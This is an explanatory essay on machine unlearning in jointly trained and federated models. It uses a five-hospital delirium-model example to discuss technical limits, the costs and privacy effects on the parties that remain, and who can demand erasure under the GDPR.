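# Who gets to decide what a jointly trained model must forget

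## What is a jointly trained model, and what can it mean for one to forget?

A jointly trained model is a machine learning model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, come from training on the data of two or more parties. Suppose five hospitals train one to predict which patients will develop delirium, a state of acute confusion, because none has enough cases to do this well alone. Two years later, when all five are using the model, one hospital wants its patients' data removed, perhaps because some patients have objected or because a new board dislikes the terms the old one signed. The other four are satisfied with the model and would prefer to leave it unchanged. How fully the departing hospital can have its data removed depends on how the five trained the model and on what counts as removal.

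### Three ways of training together

The hospitals could pool their data by sending their records to one place, where one team trains a model on the whole collection. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* tested several ways of predicting delirium, using the records of 29,479 patients from eleven Austrian hospitals. Each model was scored by its AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who becomes delirious than to a random patient who does not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models trained on a single hospital's data scored between 0.633 and 0.829, while the pooled model scored 0.855, the highest of all the models tested. But pooling requires patient records to leave the hospital, which privacy law often makes difficult.

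In federated learning, each party keeps its own records. A server sends the model to the parties, and each trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google devised the method with phones in mind. A briefing from the European Union (2025) distinguishes federations of huge numbers of small devices from federations of a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that each hold a lot of data. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) trained a heart-imaging model this way on 8,104 CT images from eight German university hospitals, then published the finished parameters for anyone to use.

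Each party can also train a separate piece, and somebody combines the pieces afterwards. The Austrian researchers also did this, training one model per hospital and averaging the models' predictions. (They call the result federated learning, although it works by combining finished models.) In the language model design described in *FlexOlmo* (2025), every data owner starts from the same public model and trains a module on private data, and the final model joins the modules. Removing a module removes that owner's data from the model.

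### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, introduced by McMahan and colleagues, is the usual starting point for federated learning. In an example that follows a single model parameter, hospitals A to E hold 4,000, 3,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 patient records, 10,000 in all.

1. The server sends the current model to all five hospitals. The parameter stands at 1.00.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a few passes. The parameter moves to 1.20 at A, stays at 1.00 at B, and moves to 0.80 at C, 1.40 at D and 0.60 at E.
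3. Each hospital sends its altered copy back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the copies and weights each by its hospital's share of the records: 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 1.07.

The new value is the sum over all hospitals of (nₖ / n) · wₖ, where nₖ is the number of records at hospital k, n is the total across all hospitals and wₖ is the value that hospital k sent back. The server then sends out 1.07 to begin the next round.

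The averaging works because the models return to a common starting point in every round. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small digit-recognition models that had started from different random values, and got a bad model. When the two started from the same values, the average did better than either.

### Why subtraction fails

A simple count can forget a contribution exactly. The five hospitals report 120, 80, 45, 30 and 25 cases of delirium, 300 in total. If the hospital with 45 cases leaves, the total becomes 255, the same as if it had never joined. Some machine learning models behave like this. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang showed that many algorithms can run on a small number of stored sums, so forgetting a record means subtracting its contribution from the sums and recomputing the model. For one malware detector, this took less than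 a second, while retraining took more than a day.

The same trick works for federated averaging, but only for one round. If hospital A leaves after the round above, the server can subtract A's 0.48 from 1.07 and divide by the remaining 0.6 to get 0.98, which is what the other four hospitals would have produced without A. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) applies this arithmetic to language models that specialise in different fields and have been merged once by simple averaging. But merging only once risks poor quality. McMahan and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the average of separately trained models is no better than a model trained on a single party's data.

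Subtraction no longer works in round two. Hospital B now trains from 1.07, a value that already reflects A's patients, so B's update depends on them too. Without A, B would have started from 0.98 and sent a different update. Deleting A's round-two update doesn't remove the effect of its round-one update on B, C, D and E, and each further round adds to this indirect influence. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) lists this among the basic obstacles, because rolling back one party's past contribution invalidates the averages that came after it. The server may not have the stored updates needed for a rollback anyway. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates after use and thought it better for privacy to discard them.

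Pooling does not help, because ordinary neural network training has the same chain. The training program feeds records to the network in small random batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, observe that every adjustment therefore reflects all earlier ones, so no portion of the weights belongs to hospital A alone. They knew of no efficient way to measure a single record's effect on the final parameters. The number of records a party contributes is also a poor guide to its influence. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, build on findings that some periods of training affect a model far more lastingly than others, so that a party's influence depends on when it took part and how closely its updates aligned with those of other parties.

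### Five things that "forget" can mean

The departing hospital's request could come to any of five things, and they differ most in what they leave behind.

Deleting the source records does not change the trained model, which keeps whatever it learned from them. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) discusses attacks that reveal, from the trained model alone, whether a particular record was in the training data. The European Union briefing likewise warns against assuming that a federated model is anonymous.

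Exclusion from future training keeps the data out of later models but leaves the existing model in service. LinkedIn offers its members this option. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's rule that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place", and Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) found the same rule a year later. *Memory Undone* (2026) counts both deletion and systematic omission as forgetting, but argues that they raise different governance questions. For the five hospitals, exclusion has little immediate effect, since it places almost no burden on the four that stay and gives almost no benefit to the one that leaves.

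Exact unlearning produces the model that training without the removed data would have given, usually by retraining on what remains. Because training involves chance, the same data yield a slightly different model on each run, so the definition requires the forgetting procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. The resulting model loses whatever it learned only from hospital A's records, but it may keep much of what those records contained because other hospitals' records contained it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of memorisation that illustrates this. The score is the probability that the model gets a record right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. It is close to zero for an ordinary case of delirium and high for a strange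 case that only hospital A ever saw, which the retrained model loses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that a retrained generative model may even produce a deleted phone number, since it has still learned what phone numbers look like.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters until the model behaves roughly like the retrained one. A common definition uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that the adjusted model falls in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability for a retrained model, plus δ, and the same must hold the other way round. If both numbers are zero, this is exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Some trace of the data therefore remains, but the guarantee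 limits its size. Bogen and colleagues caution that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for simpler models than today's generative ones, and that a method can lose its guarantee when practice departs from the proof's assumptions.

Output suppression blocks certain answers, for instance with a filter, but leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model keeps everything it learned. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole may need to keep the information that somebody wanted gone. For example, a filter that keeps a patient's name out of the answers will usually contain that name.

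None of the five affects copies that have left the consortium. After Tölle and colleagues published their parameters, a hospital that changed its mind could change only later versions of the model.

### The quarrel over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that language model researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that set. In their view, much of the other work called unlearning is a different activity, such as training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain phrases, overwriting a fact or filtering the output. These aims are legitimate, but they depend on somebody's policy about what a model should say rather than on a list of records to delete.

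Their best evidence comes from the benchmarks, the standard tests in the field. Two common ones, RWKU and WMDP, don't include a comparison with a retrained model. TOFU does, but several later studies dropped it. Without it, a model can score well by declining to answer, and paraphrased questions or a little further training often bring the supposedly forgotten material back. In the hospital example, a model that never mentions hospital A's patients may still get part of its accuracy from their records.

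Yoon and colleagues accept the objection that silence may be all a worried person needs, but they deny that silence should be called forgetting. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers should then say what they compared against instead, or make a weaker claim. That is a fair rule for scientific papers, but it doesn't help an operator who faces a deletion request and cannot retrain.

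People who want stricter terms disagree on what they should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, which is nearly the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues propose. A promise to "unlearn" a party's data is therefore indefinite unless the joint training agreement defines the word.

### Who has a stake, and in what

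Data subjects, the living people the records describe, may fear exposure or want no part in the project. They often learn late that a model affects them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees no need to request deletion until she learns, weeks after a model's release, that it has begun to repeat her personal information.

A contributing organisation that leaves wants control over its data or relief from liability, while those that stay want the model to keep working. Some have more at stake than others. An Austrian hospital whose own model scored 0.633 would lose far more if the joint model ended than one whose own model scored 0.829.

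Cooperatives and communities request deletion on behalf of many people. In another example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, a guild of romance authors votes, and all its members then request deletion from a language model trained on their novels. Such a request could remove most of a genre from the model, and it includes the authors who voted against it.

The model's operator wants requests to be few and predictable. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) proposes preparing a model during training to forget the data people are most likely to revoke, and calls the choice of those data "largely a managerial decision". Patients and hospitals might disagree. Sometimes the operator wants to remove data over the objections of the party that supplied them. Cao and Yang worried about malware samples that attackers had planted in the training data, and Nguyen and Pham test their method on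 a party whose labels somebody has deliberately falsified.

Users, here doctors and their patients, want an accurate model that does not change from month to month. Many of them contributed no data and signed no agreement. Regulators and courts want compliance they can check, and sometimes want records kept as evidence.

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, doubt that the technical methods of unlearning match its ethical goals, and they distinguish three senses of the word by the needs each can serve. The hospital case somewhat supports their doubt. Output suppression may satisfy a patient who fears exposure, but it will not satisfy a hospital that has withdrawn its permission. The doctors on the ward might prefer that the patient and the hospital both accept having the data excluded from the next version.

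Removing data from a jointly trained model raises three questions: who may ask for removal, who decides whether it happens, and who bears the burden. When a customer tells a shop to delete an address, the customer asks, the law largely decides and the shop does the work. When five hospitals train a model together, the request may come from a patient, a hospital, or an operator who suspects bad data. The decision could rest with the hospital that supplied the data, with all five or with a court. The burden can fall on hospitals that neither asked nor decided. A federated server holds no records, so retraining requires the remaining hospitals to run their machines again, and Nguyen and Pham criticise existing methods for relying on those parties to stay available. The four may also lose whatever accuracy the fifth hospital's records gave them. Bourtoule and colleagues describe unlearning as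 a game between a service provider and its users, with no role for the other four hospitals. Any user may revoke data, and the provider must then produce a clean model and convince that user that it is clean.

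## What does one party's deletion do to the others?

If hospital A withdraws and the consortium retrains without it, the other four hospitals supply the computing and get a different model from the one they agreed to build. The new model may be less accurate, and accuracy may fall more for some groups of patients than for others. Anyone who compares the old and new models may also learn something about people who never asked to leave.

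### Who does the retraining

Nguyen and Pham measured the traffic and computing needed for retraining in a simulated federation of 64 parties, after removing one with falsified labels. Their model was ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, and one of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Full retraining involved all 63 remaining parties and sent 845 gigabytes between the server and the parties. Their own method, which involves only 25 parties for 20 rounds, sent 259 gigabytes and used roughly 60 per cent less computing.

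That saving also changes who does the retraining. The server ranks the remaining parties and prefers those whose past updates agreed with the shared model but differed from the leaver's. So the parties that retrain on everyone's behalf tend to be the ones with least in common with the leaver, while the other 38 wait. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, think it unfair to burden parties that had no part in the request, and by their count most of fifteen earlier methods do so. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedShard*, warn of "cascaded leaving", in which one departure sets off others. A party that is asked to retrain repeatedly has a reason to leave too, and game theorists can model such a chain of exits.

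Approximate unlearning is much faster than retraining. In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu (2026) timed eleven methods on medical images, and all but one ran between about 15 and 107 times as fast as retraining, although several left detectable traces of the removed records. But a faster method can make the model less accurate for the remaining parties. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, Nguyen and Pham's retrained model classified 55 per cent of the remaining parties' images correctly. Of the seven quicker methods they compared with their own, the best reached 42 per cent and three fell below 5 per cent. Two of those three, FedEraser and FedRecovery, had stayed close to retraining or done better in most of Chen and Shu's tests. If a joint training agreement only names a method, the remaining parties can therefore predict little about how much accuracy they will lose.

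### How much accuracy goes

Retraining itself may reduce the model's performance for the others very little. Chen and Shu divided public medical datasets among simulated hospitals, 20 in the main classification tests and 8 to 12 in the tests with questions about images. They trained a shared model, removed one hospital and retrained without it, using three random starts. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show the share of correct answers, except for polyps, where they measure the overlap between the model's outline and the true one.

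| Task | Remaining hospitals, before | Remaining hospitals, after | Departing hospital, before | Departing hospital, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.642 | 0.604 | 0.485 | 0.407 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Colon tissue | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Retinal scans | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Outlining polyps | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.570 | 0.557 |
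| Questions about radiology images | 0.47 | 0.485 | 0.49 | 0.235 |

The hospitals that stayed lost at most four points, and on three of the six tasks they gained slightly. On retinal scans, the loss of 0.017 was smaller than the 0.029 spread between retraining runs. The model did worse on the departing hospital's own data every time. Even in a federation of only three London hospitals, whose model converts one kind of MRI scan into another, image quality for the remaining two rose only slightly, from 22.83 to 23.01 decibels.

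These results weaken the case for giving the other parties a say, because a loss of one or two points is a weak reason to let one hospital block another from deleting its records.

But these averages over all the remaining hospitals can hide a large loss at one of them. Huang and colleagues measured each party separately in a federation of nine that recognise handwritten or printed digits, three with clean scans, three with photographs of house numbers and three with postal digits. One party deleted its images of the digit zero and retrained locally. The three postal parties' accuracy on zeros rose from between 26 and 29 per cent to between 52 and 54, while most of the others hardly changed. In their tests with photographs, one uninvolved party's accuracy on the deleted category dropped by 26 per cent, while two others improved from 60 to 73 per cent and from 33 to 67. These results show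 that a deletion can raise accuracy at some uninvolved parties and lower it at others, but they come from deleting a single category from a single party, so they are little guide to the size of the effect when a whole hospital leaves. A cruder method, which switches off the parts of the network that respond most to zeros, left all nine parties unable to recognise a zero.

The remaining hospitals' scores can also fail to show a loss. Chen and Shu ran a harder test in which the departing hospital was the only one with cases of a certain class. The retrained model's scores looked harmless, at 0.674 on blood cells, 0.760 on organs and 0.547 on colon tissue, but Chen and Shu computed them on the remaining hospitals' data, which contain no case of the missing class. When they removed a whole class from every hospital, the retrained models recognised almost none of it. Hospital B would discover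 such a gap only when its first patient with that condition arrived.

The size of the departure also matters. *pFedUL* (2026) covers federations in which each party keeps some personal layers of the model on top of shared ones. It says removal is harder on those who stay when the leaver held a large share of the data, or when many rounds of joint training have fitted the personal layers closely to the shared ones. This argument is based on how the models work, without measurements for each factor. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) tested an approximate method by removing two, four, six and then eight of ten parties. Fairness among the remaining parties stayed close to that of a retrained model until eight had gone. Because the comparison is with retraining, it shows only that the approximate method added little unfairness of its own.

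### When people coordinate their requests

Experiments usually delete records at random or remove an arbitrary party. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen object that real requests depend on what people want, whom they know and what they have seen the model do. They call a request adaptive if the requester can react to earlier changes in the model, and collective if it draws on knowledge of the whole training set, for instance because requesters have talked to each other.

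Bob is their example of someone who cannot adapt. A company lets people test a model and request deletion before it publishes the final weights. Bob tests the model, sees nothing about himself and makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together, and the published model repeats Bob's personal information. Other people's deletions have harmed him, and he has no later chance to object.

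Cianfarani and Cohen's example of a collective request is the romance authors' guild, whose vote decides for all its members. To see how much coordination could matter, they analyse a simple setting. The population consists of subgroups, each with one correct yes-or-no label. The best possible model memorises the label of every subgroup in its training data and guesses on the rest. Deleting some of a subgroup's records changes nothing, but deleting the last one leaves the model guessing, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. They then assume a worst-case requester, who wants to do as much damage as possible with a limited number of deletions. Choosing which records to delete is then a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most value into a bag of fixed capacity. Each subgroup is an item, whose weight is its number of records and whose value is its share of the population.

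Suppose there are two subgroups, each making up half the population and each expected to supply 500 records, and the requester may delete 500.

1. By chance, each subgroup has more than 500 records about half the time, and then nobody can remove it completely.
2. A requester who knows the actual counts goes for the smaller subgroup. This fails only if both are too large, so it works about three times in four.
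3. A requester who doesn't know the counts has to guess, and succeeds about half the time.
4. Success leaves the model guessing about half the population, so it errs in 25 per cent of cases. The expected error is 18.75 per cent with knowledge and 12.5 per cent without.

Knowing the whole dataset makes the damage one and a half times as large. Watching the model between deletions helped much less. In the most favourable case Cianfarani and Cohen found, it let a lone requester do about 6 per cent more damage.

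They also tested the idea on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They deleted 9,000 photographs in batches of 1,000, retrained after each batch and averaged four trials. After random deletion, the model classified 83.2 per cent of test images correctly. A requester who first deleted the photographs with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to 81.6 per cent. A record's Shapley value measures how much it adds to the model's accuracy, averaged over all possible sets of other records. When the requester recalculated these values as the deletions went on, accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent.

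The last figure requires someone who sees the entire training set, recalculates as the model changes and wants to damage it. The romance guild wants its books removed and has no reason to choose the most damaging ones. In federated learning no party sees the others' records, which makes such an attack harder. Coordinated deletion without recalculation lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points more than random deletion, and accuracy hardly fell with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method. Cianfarani and Cohen call their results a proof of concept, on one dataset and one type of network, and note that an operator might collect fresh data to replace what was deleted.

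They also connect their work to research by Vincent and colleagues on "data strikes", in which people withhold data to put pressure on a company. A guild that can damage a model by leaving has bargaining power, which members of a cooperative may well want. The threat of a deletion can therefore affect the other parties even if the deletion never happens.

### Whom the model stops serving

If a model loses a subgroup when that subgroup's last records are deleted, small subgroups are probably most at risk. If hospital E, with its 500 records, treats nearly all the consortium's patients from one minority, its departure would barely change the model's average performance but could make the model unreliable for that minority at every hospital.

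Evidence on real groups of people is thinner. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports experiments on models that learn from networks of connected people, using the German dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute. Deleting a share of the disadvantaged group's records reduced accuracy more and introduced more bias than deleting the same share of the advantaged group's. Chen and Shu found small losses, but they report averages for the remaining hospitals rather than separate scores by patients' age or sex, so their results don't show whether the same happens in medical federations.

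*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers had CLIP sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, then made it forget the category of young women. In one version of CLIP, accuracy on young women fell from 98.8 per cent to zero, while accuracy on old women rose by 71 points, because the classifier now labelled most women as old. Accuracy on young men barely changed. This is weak evidence about deletion, because the experiment altered the classifier's categories and removed no training data. A classifier that has lost one of four possible answers must give one of the other three. Still, the result suggests a risk in blocking a category instead of deleting data. An operator who does this to satisfy one party's request may cause the model to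 misclassify that party's cases for everyone.

### How a deletion can expose those who stay

The effect on privacy is the least intuitive because it can occur even when the operator removes the data perfectly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the median, the middle value in a sorted list. If the list has an even number of values, the paper uses the lower of the two in the middle.

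Suppose a hospital publishes the median number of days that five patients spent in delirium. The values are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11, so it publishes 5. Alice, whose value is 11, asks the hospital to delete her record. The hospital recalculates from 2, 3, 5 and 8, takes the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 3. That is the exact value of another patient, Carol, who never asked for anything. Alice could not have learned it without deleting her own record. If the hospital instead published the average of the two middle values, 4, Alice could still work out Carol's value because she remembers the earlier median of 5.

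Cohen and colleagues accept that their median example is open to the objection that publishing an exact median reveals somebody's value before anyone deletes anything. Their second example uses k-means clustering, a common method that sorts data points into groups and publishes each group's average. Deleting a point can shift the boundary between two groups so that another person's point moves across. Suppose the left-hand group had three values averaging 3, and after the deletion it has two values averaging 0.5. Its total has gone from 9 to 1, so the value that moved was 8. An attacker who controls some of the points can often infer the group sizes too, and in simulations Cohen and colleagues recovered other people's points this way several times in a run.

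Their main answer to the objection is a theorem. It concerns differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a result so that no single record can change it much. In plain words, there are tasks that an operator can carry out once with strong privacy for everyone, but for which perfect retraining lets a person who controls a few records reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them. The number of records needed can grow as slowly as one likes while the dataset grows. The proof builds such a task:

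1. The dataset contains ordinary records and some that carry a star. The operator must publish approximate answers to a batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of stars decides which batch.
2. The attacker owns the starred records. The first publication answers one batch, with enough noise to keep everyone safe.
3. The attacker deletes enough stars to move to the next batch. A perfectly retrained result has to answer the new questions, because that is what the task demands for the smaller number of stars.
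4. After all the batches, the attacker has rough answers to every question. Earlier work by Dwork and Yekhanin shows that such a collection is enough to rebuild nearly all the ordinary records.

The theorem shows that an operator who has retrained from scratch, the strictest standard of deletion, cannot conclude from that alone that the remaining patients are as safe as before. It doesn't show that retraining a delirium model would leak patient records, and no hospital would train a model on this task. Cohen and colleagues add that existing algorithms are not necessarily bad, and that some could be justified under the new definition they propose.

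Experiments on ordinary models support this. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, used a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's answers whether a record was in its training data. For a delirium model, a correct guess would reveal that somebody had been a patient. Before a deletion, the attack identified 80.27 per cent of the retained CIFAR-10 records as training data. After retraining, it identified 90.87 per cent. On three other image datasets, the rise was between about 6.5 and 11 percentage points. These figures count only hits, so an attack that labelled every record as training data would score 100 per cent. Part of the rise may therefore come from the attack labelling more records as training data, whether or not they were.

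Fu and colleagues then built a stronger attack that compares the model's answers before and after the deletion to sort records into deleted, retained and never used. It scored 95.6 per cent overall in one test. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that when they removed the records most exposed to membership inference, other records that had seemed safe became exposed. They call this the "privacy onion" effect.

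An attacker who compares two versions of a model needs access to both. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who request deletion usually have that access, so they can use their own request to investigate others. In federated learning, the server routinely sends each new version to every party, and a departing hospital may still hold the old one. Fu and colleagues tested three defences, and each could weaken their attack. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Processing requests in large batches would give an attacker fewer versions to compare, but would leave more people in Bob's position, unable to react to what other people's deletions have done.

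### A definition that protects the undeleted

Cohen and colleagues propose a different test of whether a deletion procedure is safe for those whose data remains. They call a procedure "undeleted-safe" if an outsider who has only the first published result and the values of the deleted records could convincingly imitate all the later results. An attacker then learns nothing new about anyone else from those later results.

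A simple total passes the test because an outsider who knows that the consortium counted 300 cases of delirium, 45 of them at the departing hospital, can work out the new total alone. The median fails because nobody can work out Carol's 3 from Alice's 11 and the first median of 5. A public bulletin board, where people post messages and later remove them, also passes. Several earlier privacy definitions for deletion ruled out both exact totals and bulletin boards, and Cohen and colleagues consider those definitions too strict.

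The definition also admits models that an operator can compute from a small number of totals, like those that Cao and Yang showed how to update by subtraction. The operator adds noise to the totals once, at the start, and then subtracts each deleted record exactly, so the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. It would have to grow if the operator also hid the values of the people who leave. Cohen and colleagues deliberately exclude those people from the guarantee, since someone may knowingly accept a risk to have their data deleted, while those who stay have made no such choice. For results that don't meet the definition, they offer a looser version in which the operator states exactly what extra information may leak.

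None of their examples is a neural network of the kind hospitals would train, so it remains unclear whether such a network could practically satisfy the definition. The definition also doesn't require deletion. Cohen and colleagues observe that an operator who publishes a median once and then ignores every request satisfies it. A consortium would therefore need a second rule to ensure that the data are deleted, and for some results, such as the exact median, no procedure can satisfy both.

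## Who has a legal right to demand that a shared model forget?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can force operators to delete data, but only living people, whom it calls data subjects, can invoke it. A patient of hospital A can request erasure, while the hospital itself has to rely on contract, copyright or trade secret law to make the other four hospitals remove its data.

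### What a patient can demand

Using someone's personal data requires a legal ground, and the patient's route to erasure depends on which ground the hospitals relied on.

| Hospitals' legal ground | What the patient can do | What can defeat the request |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw it at any time (Article 7(3)) and request erasure (Article 17) | The hospitals have another legal ground |
| A legitimate interest or a public task | Object because of the patient's own situation (Article 21) and request erasure | The hospitals show compelling reasons that outweigh the patient's interests |
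| None that is valid | Request erasure because the use was unlawful | Only the general exceptions |

The general exceptions for purposes such as research and legal claims can defeat a request under any of these grounds. Health data need an additional justification, such as explicit consent.

Withdrawing consent affects only later uses of the data. If a patient of hospital C consented in 2024 and withdraws in 2026, the 2024 training remains lawful, but hospital C must delete the record from the training data and leave it out of the next run unless it has another legal ground for using it. Whether the five hospitals may keep using the existing model depends on whether it still contains the patient's personal data. If it does, storing and running the model continues to use those data without consent. If it does not, the withdrawal affects only future training.

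### One patient, five hospitals

Under Article 26, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. That probably describes the five hospitals. According to CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, organisations that build a training dataset together for a jointly defined purpose can be joint controllers. *Joint Controllers (Article 26 GDPR)*, a guide for practitioners, explains that a party needs neither equal influence nor access to the data to qualify. The EU's Court of Justice settled the point about access in 2018, in a case about notes Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door. Federated learning therefore does not free hospital E from responsibility for A's patients, even though E never sees their records.

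Joint controllers must divide their duties in an arrangement and make its essence available to the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommends a binding contract. Whatever the contract says, a patient may exercise the same rights against any of the hospitals, and the contract does not bind the authorities.

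So a patient who has lost trust in hospital A can write to hospital E. E can't use the contract to refuse the request. Although it can't delete a record it never held, it has to get A to act and, if the model itself contains the patient's data, help correct the model. The hospitals are also jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim full compensation from E, which could then recover the others' shares. The hospitals share responsibility only for what they decided together, so A alone is responsible for the charts it keeps to treat its own patients.

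Other ways of sharing data leave the patient with fewer parties to complain to. If hospital A publishes a dataset and a company trains a model on it, the CNIL in principle treats each as responsible for its own use of the data, so the patient has to take a complaint about the model to the company. A technology firm that runs a consortium's server is a processor, acting on a controller's behalf, if it follows the hospitals' instructions on purpose and methods. If the hospitals give it a goal and let it design the system, it becomes a controller itself.

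A patient may also be hard to find in the data. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) explains that an operator doesn't have to keep names just to answer later requests. If the hospitals have removed the identifiers, they can reply that they can no longer tell which record is the patient's. The patient may then supply details that make the search possible.

Article 19 also obliges a controller that erases data to tell every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to inform others who use the data. The CNIL suggests that operators log downloads and write licences that require later users to carry out erasures too. For the German hospitals that published their heart-imaging model, these duties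 would extend to the published parameters only if the parameters contain personal data.

### Does the model contain the patient?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. Training splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and adjusts numbers that capture how the tokens relate to each other. The authority concluded that no part of the model is a record about a person, so the rights to access and erasure don't apply to the model itself. People could still ask for training records to be deleted and challenge what a chatbot writes about them. On this view, unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

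The EDPB declined to give a general answer five months later, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Its reasoning is that information can relate to a person even in an encoded form. Parameters may look nothing like the original records and still let somebody recover them. The EDPB therefore asks the national authorities to judge each model separately, and it regards a model as anonymous only if two things are true:

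1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that queries would bring out such data, intentionally or not, is insignificant too.

The authorities must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of a model. Some models fail this test automatically, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. A delirium model does not fail automatically, because its purpose is to predict new patients' risk. But the EDPB mentions membership inference, which could expose the patients in the model's training data, as a realistic way of extracting information. The result may also change over time, because a deletion can expose the records that remain, so a consortium that has passed the test once would be wise to repeat it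 after each retraining.

National authorities should take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion. Hamburg's position can therefore hardly still serve as a general rule, although a particular language model could still pass the test. The CNIL leans the other way from Hamburg. In its 2026 guidance, it cites the opinion for the view that the GDPR applies to most models trained on personal data, which goes further than the EDPB's wording.

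The CNIL also lists signs that an operator should attack its own model to see what data it reveals, such as rare or duplicated records or a large number of parameters relative to the amount of training data. Even if the model fails this test, the system containing it can fall outside the GDPR if nobody can retrieve the model and the system limits what it reveals. Each hospital therefore has some power over the legal position of the others. Five hospitals that keep the model behind a restricted interface may have nothing to erase from it, but that may change for all of them if one publishes the parameters.

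A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, includes some of its training records in the finished model, and the CNIL considers it technically possible to exercise rights over its parameters. But it says the operator of a neural network usually cannot tell which parameters correspond to a particular person.

The opinion helps the hospitals less than it would help most operators, because the EDPB's analysis expressly excluded the special rules on sensitive data, such as health records.

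### Must the hospitals retrain?

In 2024 the CNIL told operators of models covered by the GDPR to consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate. In 2026 it made retraining the default for operators that still hold the training data. The GDPR gives a controller one month to answer a request, plus two more if the requests are complex or numerous, so an operator may take up to three months and handle many requests in one retraining run. The operator must tell the people concerned how long this will take, give the model's users the updated version, and require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions.

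Grouping erasure requests greatly reduces the traffic from retraining. Nguyen and Pham measured 845 gigabytes of traffic for one full retraining of their 64-party federation. If 100 people a year asked for erasure, retraining for each request would send 84,500 gigabytes a year, while retraining four times a year would send 3,380.

An operator may use other measures instead of retraining, such as output filters, if it can show that retraining would be disproportionate and that the other measures work well enough. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a list of blocked names. Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm their disclosure could do, and how far retraining would restrict the operator's freedom to run its business.

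In federated learning nobody holds all the training data, but the hospitals hold it between them, and if they are joint controllers it seems fair to count them together when applying the condition about still holding that data. Any hospital that has already deleted its training records then makes it harder for the others to comply. If a consortium deletes all its training data after the final round, the default no longer applies to it, and it can defend the deletion as good privacy practice, since the GDPR doesn't allow anyone to keep personal data longer than necessary.

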